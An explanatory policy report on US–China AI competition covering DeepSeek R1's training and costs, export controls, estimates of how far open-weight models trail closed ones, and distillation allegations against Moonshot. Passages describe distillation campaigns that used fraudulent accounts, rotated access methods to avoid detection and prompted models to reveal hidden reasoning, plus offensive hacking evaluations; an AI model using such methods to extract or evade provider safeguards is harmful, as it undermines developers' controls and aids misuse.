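R1 came out four months after the preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after the full model. These lags are measured from public release, so they leave out the time OpenAI had already spent developing the technique. OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, a month before R1 came out, so DeepSeek caught up with a capability but didn't take the lead.

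The training was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model that it had released in December 2024. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, typically 16. A program then compared mathematical results with the known solution, or ran code against tests, and gave each answer a reward *r*. It also rewarded answers that set out their reasoning in the required format. The training method, called group relative policy optimization, turned each reward into a score relative to the group:

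*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a question are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The next update makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek also limited the size of each update and penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference version. Common earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. DeepSeek used the group's average instead, which saved that compute.

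DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3 without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the mathematics competition during training and began to check its own steps, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek started by training V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the improved model to help produce about 800,000 examples, retrained V3 on them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

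DeepSeek also trained six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples and released them at the same time. Some could run on a laptop, so a technique OpenAI had kept secret was available to almost anyone within months.

### What the cost figures leave out

Many news reports said R1 cost less than $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3 and covers only the base model. DeepSeek published the cost of the later stages in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper.

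| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, the base model | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

These are the costs of renting the chips for the successful runs. They don't include staff, data, the earlier research and failed experiments that led to the final design, or the cost of owning a large stock of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this. A rival could perhaps repeat the last run for $6 million, but building a company like DeepSeek would cost more.

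The reasoning stage added only about 5% to the chip time that V3 had needed, and this matters more for how long leads last. A new technique takes little compute to copy while everyone is still using it on a small scale, so a lead in compute gives little protection until the leader scales the technique up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this point in January 2025, when he argued that R1 was no reason to give up on chip controls.

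DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and ran R1's reinforcement learning on 512. It also acknowledged using older A100s for preliminary experiments. Its engineers made up for the H800's slow links by reserving part of each chip for communication, so it could exchange data while calculating. Because companies could buy the H800 legally until October 2023, R1 is good evidence that BIS drew its first limit badly, but much weaker evidence against the stricter limits that followed.

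### Why a compute lead erodes

Followers can catch up with fewer chips because training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes compute *C* today, then after *t* months it takes

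*C*(*t*) = *C* × 6<sup>−*t*/12</sup>.

The compute requirement falls sixfold a year, so it halves about every 4.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 6). A rival with a tenth of the compute that the leader used can match the leader's result after about 15 months (12 × ln 10 / ln 6). A lag of 4 months corresponds to 1.8 times less compute, and a lag of 7 months to 2.8 times less.

The results depend heavily on the yearly gain, which is hard to measure.

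| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed halves in | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Compute gap implied by a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 2.2 to 3.8 times |

This arithmetic assumes that the rival gets the leader's methods as soon as the leader has them. If the leader keeps its methods secret, the rival falls further behind. The arithmetic also assumes that efficiency improves smoothly, and equally for every capability and model size. It leaves out distillation and theft, which can both shorten a lag without any gain in efficiency. Finally, it assumes that the rival's compute stays fixed, which is unlikely. If that compute doubles every year, the rival's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gap closes in 11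 months instead of 15.

A single case can stray far from the trend, as DeepSeek's V3 did. Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Five months later, V3 outscored it on most of DeepSeek's tests after about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly one-eleventh as many. At a sixfold yearly gain, five months should have cut the requirement by a factor of only about 2.1. Part of the difference is that Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every word, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Meta could have chosen such a design too. A rival's lag is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how many chips it has.

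### What the leader keeps

The leader can also use better methods, which Pilz and colleagues call the "performance effect". If both budgets stay fixed, both sides get every improvement, and the leader keeps ten times as much compute, the rival stays about 15 months behind indefinitely. That may be good enough for a government that wants to stay ahead in general, but it helps little if the goal is to keep a particular hacking ability out of everyone else's hands.

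Compute also limits how many experiments a company can run, which it needs to find better methods. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once and tolerate more failures. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If Kaplan is right, the assumption that a rival has the same methods is less likely to hold when the rival is short of chips.

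Finally, a company needs chips to serve its users. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks because it didn't have enough servers. Reasoning models make these shortages worse because they write much more text for each answer. So a country may train a model that matches a rival's with a modest amount of compute, but still lack the chips to offer it to hundreds of millions of people or to run many copies for its own research.

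### The allegation about chips in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of getting round the export controls. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, which is built around the B300 chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia and Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling American models (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

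The word "likely" is needed because Kratsios didn't directly say that the chips in Thailand had trained K3. The legality also depends on whether Moonshot bought the servers or rented time on them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre is. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in May 2026. The law on renting was much less clear until the rule of November 2026, which also added Thailand to the list of risky destinations.

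In November a second story appeared, this time about chips inside China. Documents that Bloomberg obtained describe a deal in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for about $65 million. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Nvidia said the companies involved are not its customers. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an American export licence.

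The documents don't help settle how Moonshot trained K3, because they date the deal to August, a month after the model came out, and cover only about 256 chips, at the usual eight per server. Bloomberg estimated the price at about 350% above the going rate in the United States. Smuggling may well be common, and Stan cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips have got through, but buyers apparently pay a large premium.

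### Tighter controls or more sales

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants to cut Chinese companies off from American computing power. In the think tank's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he argues that the United States probably can't stop distillation completely, but that distillation replaces only part of the training process. Chinese companies still need chips for the rest of the process and for serving the finished models around the world, so he argues that the government should make both as hard as possible for them.

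McGuire estimates that China is 6 to 8 months behind and sees Kimi K3 as a sign that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. The model is too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced chips, and American firms make almost all of those. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), more than some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models cost.

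Some of the best evidence for this side comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The prices in the Qingyang documents also support this side. Export controls have a direct benefit for release gates too. Under the assumptions of the catch-up arithmetic, each halving of a rival's compute adds 4.6 months to its lag, so the leader could hold a model back for 4.6 months longer before the rival released an equal one.

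McGuire can't show that the controls have made China's lag longer than it would otherwise have been. China went from years behind to months behind while the controls were in force. Supporters blame sales of the H800, smuggling and rented chips. These were real gaps, but the policy has needed fixing so many times that it may need fixing again.

Nvidia and its allies in the government argue that American companies should sell chips to China so that its developers keep building with American technology. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to make them dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler also pressed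 staff to approve the sales faster. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. After the accusations against Moonshot, Huang responded by embracing Chinese AI, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia gains from selling more chips, and Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer.

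The best evidence for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that Chinese companies are learning to do without them. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and had gone back to Nvidia's. Less than a year later the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). LongCat soon ranked among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That ranking measures popularity and doesn't show that LongCat was close to the frontier.

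It isn't clear that selling American chips to China would slow the growth of its domestic chip industry. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 even when the United States allowed them, which suggests that it wants a domestic industry whatever the United States does. If so, selling H200s would give Chinese developers more compute now without keeping them dependent on American chips for long. But if the controls are driving Chinese buyers to Huawei, each year of strict enforcement brings China closer to the point where withholding American chips no longer limits its developers.

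## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

DeepSeek released R1 four months after the preview of o1, but one pair of models is a poor guide to how long closed models usually lead. Several groups have since compared many open-weight and closed models, and their estimates of the lag range from 3 to 10 months. A six-month release gate would last longer than the shortest estimated lag but not the longest.

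### How to calculate a lag

The basic method is to take an open-weight model's test score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates:

lag = open model's release date − closed model's release date

In July 2026 AISI applied this to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It gave the model 70 narrow tasks, each testing one hacking skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, and eight usually take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, so it trailed by four months.

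AISI also ran GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

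The measured lag also depends on which closed model one counts from. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so closed models had been past K2.6's level for at least five months. But K2.6 also scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out in August 2025, more than eight months before K2.6. A government that wants to know how long a capability stays out of public reach needs the eight-month figure, because it measures how long K2.6's developer took to pass a particular closed model.

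Even the release date can be unclear. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published its weights in November, so by AISI's dates it trailed Claude Mythos 5 by either four or five months.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the lag in general ability. A third estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons. The questions in eight of those benchmarks are not public.

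| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
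| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges; GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index; Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag for individual models can differ widely from the average. Epoch AI found that the open-weight DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, yet Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024.

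### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag differs most between public and private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open-weight model does, usually checking scores at steps of five percentage points. This lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, or on tasks that closely resemble them. Developers of open-weight models apparently do this more than the leading closed companies, which have more customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores for attention.

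The private figure also has problems. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. Some companies with closed models have also had access to parts of the supposedly private tests. Both would make the lag look longer than it is. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so the analysis relies on judgements about which comparisons to keep. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the human authors overruled some.

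For general ability, the true lag is probably between the public and private figures, perhaps six to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a benchmark from September 2026 that fits this guess. Models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the open-weight models were about seven months behind.

Epoch AI's four-month figure is lower partly because it counts close scores as level. Every score is uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly redraws its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in as few as 5% of these redraws. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the lag grew to six months.

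Epoch AI's May estimate also averages the lag over every day of the period, while AISI measures it on the day an open-weight model comes out. If an open-weight model is four months behind at release and its successor arrives three months later, the lag grows to seven months by the time the successor arrives and averages about five and a half. So the two organisations could report different lags for the same models.

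Testers may also underestimate a model if they put little effort into finding instructions and tools that suit it, since these often improve its performance. AISI didn't adjust its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with one model and plenty of time would probably adjust the set-up to suit that model.

Finally, all these estimates measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match. They don't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, because a gap that is still open has no final length to include in the average. In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight developers had taken four months to match February's closed models. But Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and it warned that its result didn't predict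 how soon an open-weight model would match those.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The estimates don't agree on a trend either. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months, so the later estimate of 4 to 7 months meant open models had clearly narrowed the gap. In December 2026, AISI reported that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from 3.5 months to 4, but Epoch changed its method in between, and 4 is well within the earlier margin of error. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks.

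Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim that the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long an open-weight model took to match the closed model that began the era. The second era began with OpenAI's o1, which an open-weight model matched after 8.5 months. In the third, the era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

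Three eras are too few to establish a halving of the lag, especially since the researchers chose where each one starts. Their figure for the second era also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. R1 matched o1 in DeepSeek's own tests in January 2025, but on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks it was still 12 points behind and didn't catch up until an updated version in May.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

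Companies finish models before they release them, and a lag between releases leaves this time out. If "delay" means the time from the end of training to release, then:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it waited about 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Suppose a leader waits 114 days after training to release its model, an open-weight developer waits one month, and the open-weight model comes out four months after the leader's. The open-weight developer is then almost seven months behind in what it can build.

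A release gate lengthens the leader's delay, which shortens the published lag even if followers get no faster. Some of the apparent catching up in 2026 could be because closed companies tested their models for longer. Cloutier and colleagues reject this explanation because the delay for GPT-4 was even longer. That example shows that long delays are not new, but one old case doesn't settle the question.

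This also leaves more time for a gate than the published lags suggest. If a leader would spend 114 days testing anyway, and open-weight developers match its releases after 4 to 7 months, they reach its level about 8 to 11 months after it finishes training. A gate that runs alongside normal testing uses up less of the lead than one that starts afterwards. But this holds only for followers that can catch up without access to the leader's model, because a follower that relies on distillation may have to wait for the release before starting.

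Some models stay internal for much longer, or are never released. Epoch AI warns that closed companies hold back their best models for reasons of safety, business or competition, and its index can't include those models. When AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, it noted that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes August experiments on Astra, then among the company's newest models, under tight security restrictions. Nobody outside these companies can say how many months such models would add to the lag.

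### Costs and real use

Open-weight models are cheaper to use, which benchmark scores don't reflect. AISI calculated that, at the developers' own prices, one long run on a cyber range would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

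For the price of one Opus run on the range, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison leaves out this advantage. The extra runs may not help much on long attacks, because a weak model can fail at the same step each time. On those attacks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and not at the frontier.

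Large open-weight models need expensive servers, so it takes longer for a capability to reach ordinary people's home computers than to appear in an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts this longer lag at less than a year. Until then, most people have to rent the model from a hosting company, which could in principle watch for misuse, though a determined user can switch hosts or rent a bare server.

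Benchmarks also differ from daily work. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, yet the firm's staff preferred Fable, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the lag on real tasks is longer than even the private benchmarks suggest. But many customers evidently find the open-weight models good enough. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March 2026.

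A model can also be months behind and still be dangerous. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six or seven months behind by Barry's figures. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 still turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at about $1,000 each, in a controlled test by Epoch AI.

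### Whether automated research will make leads grow

So far, followers have repeatedly caught up within months. Some people expect this to end once AI does much of the work of AI research. A company with the best model could use it to build a better one sooner, use that to build the next, and pull further ahead each time. The company wouldn't have to release any of these models, so a release gate would hardly slow it down.

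OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much AI agents contribute to its research. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports results OpenAI published in November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

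Faster research doesn't automatically lengthen a lag. Suppose an open-weight developer is five months behind, both sides advance at the same speed, and AI then doubles the leader's speed. There are two simple possibilities:

- The follower's speed never changes. The lag stays at five months until the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up, then grows by half a month every month. It is 8.5 months after a year.
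- The follower gets the same boost five months after the leader, when its own models have become good enough. The lag stays at five months. The leader ends up twice as far ahead in capability, because each month now brings twice the progress, but it has gained no time.

So leads compound only if followers can't get the same help at the same delay. There are two good reasons to think they can't. The leader can keep its best research model internal, so followers can't use or distil it. Agents also need chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where the strongest open-weight developers are.

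The frontier may already be moving faster. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a rise of about 9 points in eight and a half months. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, another 15 points in less than seven months. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates its scores as results come in. However, Bogaart and colleagues also found that Fable 5.2 was above the earlier trend. Neither finding shows that automated research is the cause.

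OpenAI cautions that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that agents do very little of the high-level planning. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. Staff ran more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more compute. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and limit the pace of research. Compute may become a tighter limit too.

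METR (2026) considers it credible that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress, but says it is hard to tell by how much. Agents do well on some tests of AI research, but the problems are often much simpler than those in frontier research, and most of the tests don't compare agents with people. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI's figures also lack a controlled comparison with its competitors. If those competitors' agents help them just as much, OpenAI's agents give it no advantage over them.

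Research results also spread, whether people or AI agents produce them. METR gives the example of the Muon optimizer, a more efficient way to update a model's parameters during training, which grew out of public experiments with small models. Z.ai and Moonshot soon used it in GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. A company can keep such a discovery secret for a while, as OpenAI did with the method behind o1, but keeping its advantage then depends on nobody else finding the method. Agents make independent discovery more likely, because trailing companies can use them too.

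A company may also have to restrict its own use of a powerful model. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. The restriction therefore limited the use of OpenAI's best model without stopping much research.

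AISI found roughly the same gap in hacking in December as in July, so there is no sign yet that leads are compounding there. *How far behind are open models* finds a growing lag in general ability, which is at least consistent with compounding, but that growth began in early 2025, when agents did far less research. The latest acceleration would hardly show up in either measurement, because a gap that opened in autumn 2026 will be counted only when an open-weight model closes it.

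## Kimi K3, distillation and the dispute over open weights

On 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its own service. It published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the scores were close. K3 beat Fable 5 on three of the eight coding tests Moonshot listed and GPT-5.6 Sol on six.

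American officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of American models, including Fable 5. The more K3 depended on those outputs, the more a release gate on the American models could have slowed Moonshot down.

### How good K3 was

Moonshot chose the tests in its announcement and ran some of them itself. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected that the company had tuned K3 to do well on benchmarks at the expense of other work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Moonshot itself admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two American models.

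AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for every stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which AISI had also tested GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench percentages.

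| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones in ten runs | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model but much worse than the best closed ones. It completed the full attack in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, but The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly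 defended company networks by itself once it had initial access.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on and didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The public versions of the American models refuse much of this work, so an ordinary criminal would find the gap smaller than the table suggests. The results were also preliminary, because Moonshot was still hosting the model and the institutes could run only a few of their tests. They had no authority to delay the release of the weights.

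### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from answers supplied by another, called the teacher. A company distils a rival's model in four steps.

1. It writes or collects a large number of prompts in the areas where it wants its student to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the reasoning as the teacher's developer lets users see.
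3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running code against tests or having another model grade them.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that are left.

In the last step, the student sees a prompt *x* and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>),

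where *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token that the teacher actually wrote. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, including on similar prompts that it hasn't seen.

Distillation is useful because good answers to hard problems are difficult to find. In the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, a model that gets all 16 attempts at a question wrong learns nothing from it. A teacher model's worked answer gives the student something to learn from. Such answers are also cheap. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, plus a smaller amount for the prompts.

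In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this project and the software that Chinese companies have since developed to automate such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to pay for an expensive query once and use the answer many times.

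A student model can learn only from its teacher's outputs. OpenAI and others hide most of their models' reasoning for this reason, though distillers try to recover it by asking a model to imagine and describe how it reached an answer. Distillation also doesn't reveal how the teacher was built. Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K3's predecessor, K2, to changes in design and training, and it couldn't have obtained that design by asking Claude questions. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a gain of that size ordinarily takes about six months.

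Even what distillation does transfer needs a lot of further work. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that developers usually use a frontier model's answers for a first round of training on examples. To reach the level of K3 or GLM-5.2, they then have to produce and filter more examples and do extensive reinforcement learning. The Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

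The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so much better at general tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. A model trained on those answers could learn programming without learning much about attacks. If so, filters slow the spread of the skills they cover, even when distillers can copy the rest. But K3 would show the same pattern if its developer hadn't trained it much on hacking. The weakness also didn't last, since K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 by November.

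### The evidence against Moonshot

In February 2026, months before K3 came out, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for an account to pass as a busy customer's. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it can see its own logs, so its report is some of the most direct evidence that Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers.

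The White House joined the dispute in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and called distillation a "fragile" foundation for a country's AI. He also said that the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supported sanctions against the companies responsible but acknowledged that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer.

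In a July post, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make K3. He wrote that the company had built an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection (Nusca, 2026, *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI’s growing ‘industrial distillation’ problem*). The post also contained the allegation about Nvidia chips in Thailand.

The most detailed official account is a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies said Moonshot had used millions of queries to distil 18 American models, including Fable 5, for K2 and K3. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies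 develop AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it had taken from American models.

A list of queried models is good evidence of what Moonshot collected, but it doesn't show how much the data helped. Measuring that would require training K3 again without the American data and comparing the results. No one has published such a comparison.

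K3's own behavior is weaker evidence. The model often tells users that it is Claude, and its writing resembles Fable's, as McGuire pointed out in the interview with the Council on Foreign Relations. Text by Claude must have got into K3's training data, but people post conversations with Claude all over the internet, so a developer could pick some up without querying Claude. K3's confusion about its name could come from a few stray web pages or from millions of purchased answers.

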